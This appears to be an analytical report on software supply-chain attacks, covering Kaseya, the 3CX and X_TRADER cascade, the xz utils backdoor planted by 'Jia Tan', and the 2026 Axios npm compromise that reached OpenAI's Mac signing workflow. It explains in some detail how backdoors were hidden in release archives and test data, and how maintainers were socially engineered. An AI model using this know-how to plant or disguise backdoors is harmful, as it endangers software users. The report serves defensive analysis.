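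The CyberWire said the Kaseya incident was not a supply-chain attack, at least "in the narrowest sense of the term", because Kaseya had found no evidence that anyone had altered its code. That sense is close to CISA's earlier description of an intruder who corrupts a product before the vendor ships it. Yet CISA (2021), in joint guidance with the FBI, called the incident a "supply-chain ransomware attack". Some of the confusion came from early reports, including one by Cisco Talos, that the ransomware had arrived in a malicious update.

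Talos later divided the event into two linked incidents, which is a better way to think about it. The first was an ordinary attack on the providers through an internet-facing server with an unpatched flaw. The ransomware then reached their clients, who had trusted the providers with their computers. Talos called this second incident a "service supply chain attack".

The narrow definition helps in deciding what to repair. If intruders have altered a vendor's code, every copy of the affected release is suspect, even one that seems to work normally, and the vendor has to examine its build pipeline and signing keys. Kaseya instead had to fix a flaw, and its customers had to find out whether anyone had used it against them. Comparing separate builds, as SolarWinds now does, helps only with altered code.

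The broad definition is more useful to an organization that wants to know how intruders might get in, because it prompts the organization to ask who else can run programs on its machines. To a client, a hijacked management tool and a corrupted update are much the same, since both deliver malicious code through software the client has chosen to allow. However, the term is informative only when the attacker abuses one organization's trusted position to reach another. An attack on a company through a flaw in its own web server is not a supply-chain compromise merely because the company bought the server software from somebody else.

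### What a well-defended client would have faced

Most of the victims were ordinary businesses, and there is no sign that the attackers targeted any one of them. The SolarWinds intruders, by contrast, chose which victims to pursue. The Kaseya attack is therefore good evidence that an intruder can gain a provider's reach and privileges, but not that anyone used them to enter a specific, well-defended target.

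If a well-defended firm had employed one of the breached providers, it could not have patched the flaw, which was on the provider's server. Requiring a second login code from its employees would not have helped either, because the attackers were sending commands to a program that was already installed and had high privileges.

The firm would have had to notice what the ransomware did after it arrived. The security company eSentire managed this at one organization, where it found the ransomware's installer and shut down the affected system before any encryption began. But ransomware is conspicuous, and a spy who used the same access to copy files quietly would have been harder to catch.

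CISA advised providers' clients to keep provider accounts out of administrator groups and restrict them to the systems they manage. It also advised them to monitor the provider's connections, feed its logs into their own detection systems and keep backups disconnected from the network. The advice on administrator groups is hard to follow fully when a tool needs high privileges to work, but a firm with valuable assets can still bar the provider's software from certain machines.

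Providers could have taken a simpler precaution. DIVD's *Kaseya Case Update 3* (2021) recommended taking administration pages off the public internet, or at least accepting connections only from approved addresses. Blocking an attacker's access to the server would have prevented the exploit, whether or not anyone knew about the flaw.

Attackers have continued to exploit providers' tools. In summer 2026, they took over servers running N-central, a similar product from N-able, and used them to plant hidden connections on clients' machines. According to The Hacker News' *N-able Says Attackers Take Over N-central Servers After Initial Fix Proves Incomplete* (2026), updating the server did not remove these connections, so a client could remain exposed after its provider had fixed the flaw.

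Spies have now also used this route. In October 2026 intruders used a stolen credential belonging to a backup service from ConnectWise, another supplier to managed service providers. The credential worked in the Microsoft 365 accounts of every organization that had approved the service. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reported login activity at almost 1,000 organizations, with more than 300 successful. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state group whose main aim is stealing data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026).

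Huntress also saw a separate wave of attempts against 16 organizations in fields such as national security and critical minerals. These organizations look much more like chosen targets. The attempts failed because most of the 16 did not use ConnectWise and had never given its application access, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

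## 3CX: one compromised program used to compromise another

In March 2023 attackers sent malware to customers of 3CX, a business telephone software maker, inside the company's desktop app. They had broken into 3CX's build systems, much as the SolarWinds intruders had done. They got into 3CX through another company's program, which they had also corrupted and a 3CX employee had installed. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that 3CX hired to investigate, had never before seen one software supply-chain compromise lead to another. It called the pattern "cascading" because the attackers corrupt one product, use the access of a victim at another software maker to corrupt a second product, and then reach that product's customers.

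### A retired program with a valid signature

The first program was X_TRADER, which banks and their clients used to trade futures. Its maker, Trading Technologies, told customers in September 2018 that it would retire the program, and did so in April 2020. According to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, a chronology by the journalist Kim Zetter, North Korean hackers broke into the company sometime in 2021. That November they used its certificate to sign a version of X_TRADER that contained a backdoor. This version stayed on the company's website until August 2022.

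It is unclear how the attackers built and signed the compromised X_TRADER program. If they used Trading Technologies' own build server, it is odd that nobody noticed it compiling a product the company had retired more than a year earlier. The company said it had switched off everything that ran X_TRADER, so there may be little left to examine.

In February 2022, Google's threat researchers found that North Korean hackers had planted code on the Trading Technologies website to attack its visitors. The researchers apparently did not realize that the site was also offering a corrupted installer. Mandiant told the company about the installer in April 2023, about 17 months after the attackers had signed it. Few people were likely to come across a retired program, and the backdoor was also hard to notice. Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in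 U.S. and Europe* reports that it took its instructions from an address on Trading Technologies' own website, so anyone watching the traffic would have seen a program contacting its maker.

### From a personal computer to the build servers

The 3CX employee installed X_TRADER on a personal computer in 2022, according to *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, 3CX's summary of the investigators' findings. CRN's *‘First’ Cyberattack Of Its Kind* gives the date as April 2022, but a commentator for SANS, a security-training organization, puts the download in 2023, when the file was no longer on the website. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that Mandiant did not know the exact date.

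The date determines how long the intruders had to study 3CX. If the April date is right, they had nearly a year. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a US research organization's catalog of intrusions, dates the start of the campaign to November 2022, which would have given them about four months.

The backdoor gave the attackers full control of the employee's computer, and Mandiant believes they used it to steal the employee's 3CX login. Two days after infecting the computer, they used the login to enter 3CX's network through its VPN, the encrypted connection for remote staff. Mandiant found no earlier trace of them there. According to Zero Day, the login gave them administrator-level access. They moved between machines with the help of a freely available networking tool, renamed to look like Microsoft's antivirus program, and collected more credentials along the way.

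The attackers eventually reached the servers where 3CX built its Windows and macOS apps, and installed different malware on each. On Windows systems, they encrypted part of the malware with a key unique to each machine, so an analyst who had only the file could not read that part. 3CX's *Initial Results from Mandiant Incident Response* suggests they did this to slow down investigators.

3CX then signed the corrupted apps and distributed them. After installation, the malicious code waited before contacting its operators. The New Zealand government advisory *Supply Chain Attack against 3CXDesktopApp* (CERT NZ, 2023) gives the delay as seven days, while MITRE gives it as a random period of one to four weeks. On Windows, the code then downloaded icon files from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The attackers had hidden the addresses of their servers in the icons, and one of those servers supplied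 a program that collected system information and browser history.

According to MITRE, the attackers also used a tool that adds code to a signed file without breaking the signature. A valid signature therefore did not reliably show even that the file was unaltered.

### Trading Technologies' objection

Trading Technologies rejected Mandiant's description of the event. It first said it knew "with certainty" that this was "not a supply chain attack", but dropped that sentence from a later statement, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant*. It still said that 3CX was neither its vendor nor its customer, and that it had no idea why a 3CX employee would have downloaded X_TRADER. The program did not work without a Trading Technologies account.

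The company was wrong to say it had stopped hosting X_TRADER after early 2020. It later confirmed that 97 people had downloaded the corrupted version between November 2021 and July 2022. Its point about 3CX is stronger, because 3CX's software did not contain X_TRADER or pass through it on the way to customers. Even a complete inventory of 3CX's suppliers and dependencies would therefore have left X_TRADER out. The Record's *Mandiant* defines a supply-chain attack as one that uses a trusted third party already present in the victim's network. By that definition, the compromise of 3CX through X_TRADER doesn't qualify if the program was only on the employee's own computer.

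The employee, however, was clearly the victim of a supply-chain compromise, because the program they installed was validly signed and came from its maker's official website. The term "cascading" therefore describes the attackers' path well, but it is less helpful in deciding what 3CX should have done differently. The company had no reason to vet Trading Technologies and could not easily control what employees installed at home, but it could limit what someone with an employee's login was able to reach.

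John Pescatore, a SANS commentator, argued that the cascade would never have started if 3CX had required strong authentication for all remote access, but that is probably too confident. A second login step would have prevented attackers from logging in with the stolen password alone, but attackers who controlled the employee's computer might have waited for the employee to connect and then used the open connection. 3CX could have blocked that too by admitting only company-managed computers to its network. It could also have limited the damage by keeping its build servers out of reach of ordinary staff accounts.

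3CX announced a seven-step plan that included stronger network and build security. By 2025 it had remade its build pipeline, according to Security Boulevard's *3CX’s Software Supply Chain Compromise* (2025), though that account comes from ReversingLabs, a security company that took part in the work.

### A week of alarms

Customers' security products detected the infected app before 3CX did. On 22 March a customer reported on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne, a security product, was flagging the app's update, and asked whether other vendors' products were too. 3CX's support staff told customers to take it up with SentinelOne. When one customer suggested that 3CX do so itself, a support representative replied that there were hundreds if not thousands of antivirus products and that 3CX couldn't always contact their makers, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but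 took no action*.

Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. It had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines, and when none of them flagged it, the company concluded that SentinelOne's alert was a false alarm. It checked again a few days later and got the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Galea said that security products often flag internet-telephone apps and admitted that "we didn't take it that seriously".

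The mistake is understandable because false alarms are common. But the clean scan was weak evidence. Antivirus engines often miss new malware in a signed file from a known vendor, and nearly all of them had missed the malware in CCleaner. 3CX would have learned more by asking SentinelOne what the app had done to set off the alert.

The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 March, and 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day. It told customers to uninstall the app, according to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*. Galea at first blamed an infected "upstream library". Some suspected FFmpeg, an open-source multimedia project, because one of the malicious files had its name. FFmpeg's developers replied that they distribute only source code and could not have supplied a compiled file.

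Even with a week's delay, 3CX's customers were exposed for only weeks, compared with more than eight months for SolarWinds' customers. Researchers told CRN that the shorter exposure seemed to have limited the damage.

### 600,000 customers and fewer than ten machines

3CX says it has more than 600,000 customers, including American Express, Toyota and Britain's National Health Service, and 12 million users, but the attack affected only certain versions of its desktop app. Galea thought hundreds of thousands had probably downloaded the infected update, but Mandiant did not know how many customers had. The security firm Huntress detected just over 2,700 copies of the update, according to SecureWorld (2023).

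The attackers gave very few of these victims a more capable backdoor, Gopuram. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported in Securelist's *Not just an infostealer* that the attackers had installed it on fewer than ten machines and had a specific interest in cryptocurrency companies. Kaspersky relied on data from its own products, so it may have missed some victims. Galea also said the malware had been active in only "a handful of cases", according to Cybersecurity Dive, though he had an obvious reason to play down the damage. MITRE also lists the defense sector among the later targets.

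The attackers were selective, like the CCleaner and SolarWinds intruders. Dividing Kaspersky's count by 3CX's 600,000 customers would give a misleading percentage, however, because Kaspersky counted machines, while the customers are organizations, many of which may never have installed an infected version.

Far fewer people downloaded X_TRADER, and less is known about the effects of its compromise. Symantec found four more infected organizations. Two were in the energy sector, one in the United States and one in Europe, and the other two were in financial trading. They installed the program between September and November 2022, when it was no longer on the website, so they had presumably downloaded it earlier. Symantec could not tell whether the attackers did anything on their networks. In total, the 97 downloads are known to have led to breaches at five organizations, including 3CX, which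 supplied software to hundreds of thousands of others.

### Who was responsible

Mandiant attributed both compromises to a group it calls UNC4736 and had "high confidence" that the group was connected to North Korea. According to Packet Storm's *Another Supply Chain Attack Discovered During 3CX Investigation*, Mandiant had only "moderate confidence" in a link to AppleJeus, a North Korean campaign against cryptocurrency exchanges and financial services. MITRE now treats UNC4736 and AppleJeus as the same group, within the broader set of North Korean hackers known as Lazarus.

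Kaspersky blamed Lazarus with "medium to high confidence" and published its reasons. In 2020 it had found Gopuram on the same machine as AppleJeus malware at a cryptocurrency company in Southeast Asia, and malware related to the 3CX attack used servers that other researchers had already tied to Lazarus. Kaspersky cautioned that the attackers had based one shared piece of code on an open-source program that others used. Kaspersky studied customers' machines and Mandiant studied 3CX's, where it found a different final program, so their conclusions rest on partly separate evidence. Outsiders can check much of this evidence, unlike the US government's case against Russia over SolarWinds.

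Mandiant thought the group was after money, but by April 2023 it had seen no sign that the attackers had profited. In Dark Reading's *3CX Breach Widens as Cyberattackers Drop Second-Stage Backdoor*, a Kaspersky researcher described Gopuram's purpose as espionage. The two views are compatible, because thieves who want a company's cryptocurrency would first have to learn how the company stores it.

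### Planning and opportunity

The attackers clearly planned the attack on 3CX's customers. They reached two separate build systems, prepared infected apps for both Windows and macOS, and kept their best backdoor for a few victims. They are less likely to have compromised X_TRADER in order to reach 3CX. A defunct program for professional traders would be a strange way to target a telephone-software company, but it makes sense as a way into financial firms. Symantec also thought the X_TRADER attack was probably financially motivated. If so, the attackers found that one of their victims worked for a software maker and recognized the opportunity within two days.

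Two pieces of evidence count somewhat against this explanation. First, Lazarus often approaches chosen individuals with fake job offers on LinkedIn, and the security firm ESET found close similarities between malware from one such offer and the malware in the 3CX attack, according to Krebs on Security (2023). The attackers could have steered the employee toward X_TRADER in a similar way, although there is no public evidence that they did. Second, according to Zero Day, they began registering servers for the operation in February 2022, two months before the earliest reported date of the download, though a group that runs several operations needs servers anyway.

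Opportunity still seems the better explanation for the choice of 3CX, but Mandiant did not know why the employee had downloaded the program, and learning the reason could change that conclusion.

In *Batten Down Your Packages*, a review for Google of recent supply-chain attacks, Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) report that attackers still rarely corrupt a vendor's product in this way. Most of the few cases they identified in 2025 and early 2026 were espionage operations with deliberately few targets. The most significant was a theft, in which another North Korean group took over a developer's machine at a cryptocurrency-software supplier and altered the code that one customer used to approve transactions. The group stole about $1.4 billion without breaking into the customer's own systems.

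Attackers have turned more often to open-source packages, which take much less planning to compromise. A third North Korean group was behind the March 2026 attack on the JavaScript package axios, and another chain of compromises that spring led from a security scanner to a data supplier for AI labs.

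## xz utils: a backdoor from a trusted open-source maintainer

Most compromises of open-source packages take little planning, but the backdoor in xz utils took more than two years. xz utils is a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent those years earning the trust of the project's only maintainer. In February 2024 Tan published a release containing a backdoor that let its owner run commands on other people's servers. About five weeks later an engineer investigating slow logins found the backdoor before it reached the versions of Linux that most servers run.

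### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with a few helpers and had maintained the software since 2009. By 2021 there was little new development. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which the programmer Russ Cox compiled from public emails and change records, shows how Collin came to share control of the project.

Tan's first contribution, on 29 October 2021, was a small settings file for text editors. Tan then sent several useful patches. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was neglecting one of them, though Tan had sent it only three days earlier and Collin had already accepted four others.

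In May a second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow and wrote that Tan might have a bigger role in future. In June Kumar told the list that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

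Whoever was behind Tan probably invented Kumar and Ens. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. However, the pressure may have hastened the handover rather than caused it, since Collin needed the help Tan was providing and had mentioned a bigger role for Tan before the harshest messages arrived.

By the end of 2022 Tan could add code to the repository directly, and in March 2023 Tan built a release for the first time. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified every line Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Because the translations covered so many languages, they suspect that Tan used automatic tools. Documentation and translation attract little scrutiny and make a contributor look dedicated. Tan also answered users' questions, reviewed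 other people's code competently and moved the project to GitHub, which gave Tan ownership of the new repository.

As an xz maintainer, Tan also had influence over other projects. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds random data into open-source programs to find faults. In July 2023 Tan asked it to test xz without a feature that the backdoor would later use. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an automatic check labelled the request "ready to merge" because it came from a recognized maintainer, and that OSS-Fuzz quickly approved it. A Google engineer later explained that each project decides which of its parts the service tests.

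### A trigger missing from the public repository

Tan put the two parts of the backdoor in different places so that nobody reading the public repository would see how it worked. The larger part, the payload, was in the repository, disguised as test data. A compression program needs damaged and oddly made files to test how it handles them. The project's notes had long warned that many of these files were made by hand and had no readable source. On 23 February 2024 Tan added a few more, which no test in that release used.

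The other half, the trigger, was only in the release archive. Many open-source projects publish each release as an archive prepared by a maintainer, whose tools add build files that are not in the repository, so the two normally differ. Linux distributions, the projects and companies that assemble complete Linux systems, often build from this archive. The archive for version 5.6.0, which Tan published on 24 February, contained a doctored copy of a common build script that was absent from the archives GitHub generated automatically from the repository.

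The script acted only when xz was being compiled as a package for Debian or the Red Hat family of distributions, on 64-bit PC hardware. It then extracted the payload from the test files and added it to liblzma, the library through which other programs use xz. Andres Freund, the engineer who found the backdoor, thought Tan had probably restricted the script to package builds to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

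The distributions thus compiled the backdoor themselves, on uncompromised build servers. Comparing separate builds, as SolarWinds now does, would not have revealed it, because every build would have contained the same backdoor. Signatures did not reveal it either, because Tan was authorized to issue releases.

Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the script, but a reviewer would have had to pick it out from many legitimate generated files. Arch Linux began building xz from the repository on the day Freund reported the backdoor. Another remedy is to stop the compiling step from reading test files. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that separates the phases of a build in this way and would have kept the payload out of liblzma. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) similarly called a build's access to test data "a major open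 door".

A maintainer who knew of these defenses could have worked around them, but probably only by putting more of the malicious code where others could read it.

### How a compression library reached remote login

Administrators usually log in to remote Linux servers through OpenSSH. OpenSSH does not itself use xz, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to notify systemd, the component that starts and supervises other programs, when it had started. This modification made OpenSSH load systemd's library, which in turn loaded xz's liblzma library. Code hidden in liblzma therefore ran inside OpenSSH, with OpenSSH's privileges. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had not modified OpenSSH this way, so the backdoor could not reach it on their systems.

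The payload also had to act early, because the system locks the table of function addresses shortly after OpenSSH starts. In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen had contributed a small speed improvement to xz that let liblzma run code before that happened. According to Securelist, it was Jansen's only contribution to the project. Przymus and Durieux were unsure whether the contribution was genuine. An innocent explanation is hard to believe, though, because Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version and, according to Cox, otherwise left no trace on the internet.

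The backdoor used that opening to replace the function OpenSSH used to check RSA signatures, a common way of proving identity without a password. Every login that used an RSA signature passed through the attacker's code first.

### Why only the attackers could use it

The backdoor looked for a command hidden in the data that a computer sends when it tries to log in. It ran the command only if the sender had signed it with the attackers' private key, which produces a signature that others can check but cannot forge. Lins and colleagues explain that anyone with the key could run commands on an affected server with full administrative privileges, without completing a login. For everyone else, OpenSSH still seemed to check logins normally.

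A security researcher or a criminal could therefore analyze the backdoor but not use it. This limited the damage after disclosure, because publishing the details did not give other attackers a way into servers that still had it. By contrast, anyone who learned the details of the flaw in Kaseya's product could exploit it.

### Half a second

Freund worked for Microsoft and helped develop PostgreSQL, a database program. He was running Debian's development version when he noticed that OpenSSH logins used a surprising amount of processor time. His announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reports that an attempted login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The backdoor caused the delay by searching the computer's memory for the functions it needed.

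The backdoor was hard to investigate because it stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools or when someone started the login server by hand from an ordinary terminal. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to liblzma. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found that the malicious code came from the xz project itself. He notified Debian and a private list of distribution security teams on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

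Freund was not the only person to notice something odd. From 4 March, Valgrind, a tool for finding memory faults, reported errors on Red Hat's distributions in the part of liblzma where the backdoor began. Tan published a fix that had nothing to do with the real cause, then replaced the malicious test files, saying that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, was therefore partly a repair to the backdoor. If the repair had failed, Red Hat's engineers might have found the backdoor before Freund did.

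### How near it came to stable releases

Debian added version 5.6.0 to its "unstable" branch on 26 February and to its "testing" branch on 5 March. Red Hat confirmed that the backdoored software had shipped in Fedora Rawhide, Fedora's development version, and in the beta of Fedora 40. openSUSE also distributed it. Tan had been emailing a Fedora developer since 27 February to get it included, and asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1 on the day Freund reported the backdoor.

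Cautious organizations run stable releases, which distributions change slowly. Debian's security team knew of no affected stable version, according to TechYes' *Xz utils linux backdoor attempt*. But Debian builds its next stable version from the testing branch, which had contained the backdoor for more than three weeks. Przymus and Durieux think Tan timed the attack for releases that Red Hat and Debian were preparing, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, which came out on 30 April. The timing is consistent with that view, but it does not establish that Red Hat would have included the new xz in that release.

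A change to systemd also limited Tan's time. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thought the change would have defeated the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that Tan had anticipated it and hurried. If Freund had not found the backdoor, it would probably have reached some stable systems, but distributions that adopted the newer systemd would have unknowingly closed this path to OpenSSH.

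Debian restored an older version on 28 March, but some copies of the backdoor stayed online. In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported in *Persistent Risk* (2025) that 12 Debian container images on Docker Hub, a public store, contained the backdoor. A container image packages a program with the parts of an operating system it needs. Developers build new images on top of old ones, so the backdoor had spread further, and Binarly counted more than 35 infected images in all. It had searched only a small part of Docker Hub and only for images based on Debian.

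Binarly asked Debian to remove the images. Debian declined because the risk was low and it wanted to keep its archive complete, according to Digitpatrox. Binarly conceded that the danger was limited, since an attacker would need the private key and network access to a container running the login server. But a developer who picks an old image by mistake still gets the backdoor, and deleting a dozen images from a public store seems a small loss.

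### Luck and open source

Freund was lucky to notice the delay, which came from a mistake by the attackers. A faster backdoor might have escaped him. The repository and the release archives had been public for a month, but nobody who examined them had reported the malicious code. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, conclude that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects.

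But once Freund was suspicious, openness helped him a great deal. He could compare the archive with the repository, identify the account that had added the test files, and read what Tan had told other developers about the supposed fixes. Others could check his findings immediately. Collin later reviewed all of Tan's contributions, which spanned nearly three years, and found eight malicious changes. An outsider who noticed the same delay in a commercial product could have complained to the vendor, but could not have used public records to trace the fault to one person's changes.

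The case exposed a weakness in open-source software. Tan, a stranger with no verified identity, gained control of software that much of the internet relied on, because an exhausted volunteer needed help. A company would at least have interviewed Tan before offering a job. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) calls the internet's dependence on volunteer maintainers "an untenable situation".

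Keeping the source and the build private did not protect SolarWinds' customers, however. The private build process hid SUNBURST from them for more than eight months, until one of the victims discovered it. The xz backdoor lasted about five weeks and has no confirmed victim. The xz attackers' programming mistake explains part of that difference, and two cases can't show whether open or closed software is safer.

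Hiring maintainers would not have been a reliable safeguard either. Lins and colleagues point out that employers can take dishonest staff to court, but that an attacker will try to make sabotage look like an accident. They suggest asking maintainers to prove their identity, as Debian's package maintainers do by meeting one another in person. That would deter an amateur, but an intelligence service could supply a real person with genuine identity documents. Lins and colleagues also recommend paying maintainers properly, since a maintainer with money and time can review more code and costs more to bribe.

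Researchers have tried to make detection depend less on chance. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool that runs the old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs and flags unusual behavior that appears only in the new one. In their tests, it detected 90 percent of malicious changes and 83 percent of malicious releases. They name three past incidents it would probably have prevented, but xz is not one of them. The xz backdoor would be hard for this method to detect because a generated input has almost no chance of carrying a valid signature from the attackers' key.

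*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) instead used language models to describe the differences between the compiled liblzma in version 5.6.0 and in an earlier release. GPT-5 correctly classified the new version as malicious. A smaller model classified its own descriptions of the changes as harmless, but GPT-5 classified the same descriptions as signs of malware. The result is encouraging, though GPT-5's training data may have included accounts of the backdoor.

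### What it cost and what it was for

Tan worked on xz for 29 months. According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, or about 17 a month. One capable programmer could probably manage that alongside other work. The backdoor required much rarer skills, and somebody had to run the supporting accounts. Even so, the operation may have cost less than the SolarWinds intruders spent on their servers and the manual work in each victim's network.

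The operation mainly took patience, and it could have failed if Collin had refused to share control or if systemd had dropped liblzma a year earlier. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make such an operation easier by producing a steady supply of believable contributions. If so, an attacker could try to gain trust in several projects at once and accept that most attempts would fail.

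In return, the attackers would have gained access to a vast number of servers. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages using xz utils. The count reflects how widely Linux software uses xz, but it is a poor measure of the backdoor's reach, because the backdoor worked only in the remote login software, only on certain distributions and hardware, and only where the attackers could connect to that software. A well-defended organization that accepted remote logins only from its own network would have kept them out until they found another way into the network.

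The attackers could have taken administrative control of backdoored servers that accepted logins from the internet with one connection. They would not have needed to corrupt a separate supplier for each target, and could have chosen victims after the software had spread. Tan seems to have been preparing something more. In late February, Tan introduced a tiny error that disabled a security feature limiting what the xz program can do. The error did not help the attack on OpenSSH, and Cox could not tell what it was for. On 20 March, Collin proposed listing Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

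The attackers seem to have gained nothing from the effort. Przymus and Durieux knew of no exploitation of the backdoor. A lack of suspicious login records would be weak evidence that nobody had used it, because an intruder using it would not have completed a login. The backdoor had mostly reached test systems when Freund exposed it, which is stronger evidence that there were few or no victims.

### Who was behind Jia Tan

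Many observers suspected a government. Schneier on Security called it a "nation-state attack", and Akamai's German-language analysis, *Alles, was Sie über die XZ Utils Backdoor wissen müssen*, says that operations this long are usually the work of state-backed groups. The private key fits that view, since a spy agency would not want rivals to use its backdoor against its own country's servers. The attackers also worked for more than two years without trying to profit, which most criminals would find hard to afford.

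These arguments make a state sponsor likely but don't prove one. A criminal group would also want a backdoor that only it could use, and a patient one could have sold access to servers or used that access for extortion. Akamai said it could not attribute the attack to anyone in particular.

Attempts to locate Tan have produced little. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted the time zones recorded with Tan's contributions. Of these contributions, 676 had the time zone that China shares with several neighbors, and 14 had one that is two hours ahead of UTC in winter and three in summer. Colomar inferred that Tan might live in China and work for Israel, but Finland, Greece, Romania and other countries also use the second zone.

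Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) found that Tan's working hours seemed to start at noon universal time, which is 8 a.m. in the eastern United States during daylight saving time, but they did not shift when American clocks changed. Contributors can also alter the recorded time before publishing, so the records may show only what Tan wanted people to see. The evidence that Tan was more than one person is slightly better. Two entries from June 2023 are about 90 minutes apart but were recorded in time zones five hours apart, and Hackaday noticed that Tan published both backdoored releases at unusual times of day. However, one person could have left the same records by changing a computer's clock settings and working late.

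In July 2026, FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* reported that the person behind the name was still unknown. An intelligence service remains the most plausible sponsor, but the public evidence does not point convincingly to any one country.

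## Axios and TanStack: two poisoned packages that reached OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, malicious releases of open-source JavaScript software twice forced OpenAI to replace certificates it uses to sign its apps. On 31 March, a workflow that helped sign OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded a poisoned version of Axios. The attackers had tricked an Axios maintainer into giving them control of his computer. In May, two OpenAI employees' computers downloaded poisoned packages from TanStack. The attacker had made TanStack's own release pipeline publish the malware, without stealing anyone's password.

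There is no sign that the attackers in either case were targeting OpenAI. They poisoned software used by many companies, including OpenAI.

### How attackers deceived the Axios maintainer

JavaScript programs use Axios to exchange data with web servers. The attackers poisoned two release lines of the package, which typically have more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Google's threat researchers.

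About two weeks before the attack, the attackers contacted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, posing as the founder of a real company. They had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a Slack workspace where the channels shared LinkedIn posts and the members included what he later took to be fake profiles of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers. He then joined a Microsoft Teams video meeting, apparently with several people present, and saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item because he assumed it had to do with Teams, and it gave the attackers remote control of his computer.

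Saayman gave this account himself, as quoted by Solar Designer (2026) in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list. He told users that the attackers had tailored the approach "specifically to me", according to The Hacker News (2026). Jia Tan needed more than a year to gain publishing rights over xz, but Saayman already had those rights over Axios, so the attackers needed only a couple of weeks and a convincing meeting.

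They used his npm credentials to publish the first malicious version, 1.14.1, at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. A second followed about 40 minutes later. Both contained a new dependency called plain-crypto-js, which the attackers had first published the previous morning, perhaps so that its name would not be brand new. A package on npm can include a script that runs automatically during installation. Anyone who installed either version therefore ran the attackers' program, even if they never used Axios. The program downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux, then tried to delete itself and replace the file that had launched it with an innocent-looking one.

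Outsiders noticed the compromise within the hour. When users reported it on the project's GitHub page, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another Axios contributor pointed out the deletions and contacted npm directly. The malicious versions were gone by 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared.

Google attributed the attack the same day to UNC1069, a financially motivated group with links to North Korea that has been active since at least 2018. Google's strongest evidence is the backdoor, an updated version of one the group had used before. Both versions send the same unusual identifying text to their servers and save files in the same places. Google also traced the attackers' server to a VPN address that UNC1069 had used, but this is weak evidence on its own because a commercial VPN has many customers. Saayman noticed that the deception matched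 Google's earlier description of the group's methods. Overall, the attribution is reasonably well supported.

Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, judged "with reasonable confidence" that this campaign was unrelated to that of TeamPCP, a criminal group that had poisoned several security and AI packages earlier that month.

### A malicious release in OpenAI's signing workflow

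According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the company's Mac signing workflow downloaded and executed the malicious release, Axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate for signing ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of the coding tool Codex, and to the material OpenAI used for notarization. Notarization is an Apple check, and macOS by default blocks newly downloaded apps that haven't passed it.

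An attacker who copied both could have made malware look like a genuine OpenAI app. They would still have had to persuade people to install it, since a signing certificate gives no access to OpenAI's download servers. But they would have had much of what they needed to cause a cascade like the one at 3CX.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to take the certificate, but treated it as compromised anyway. It cited when the malware ran, when the workflow loaded the certificate, and the order of the steps, but gave no actual times. The conclusion may well be right, but the backdoor that Google analyzed checked for instructions from its operators every 60 seconds, so a certificate loaded after the infection could still have been at risk if the backdoor was running.

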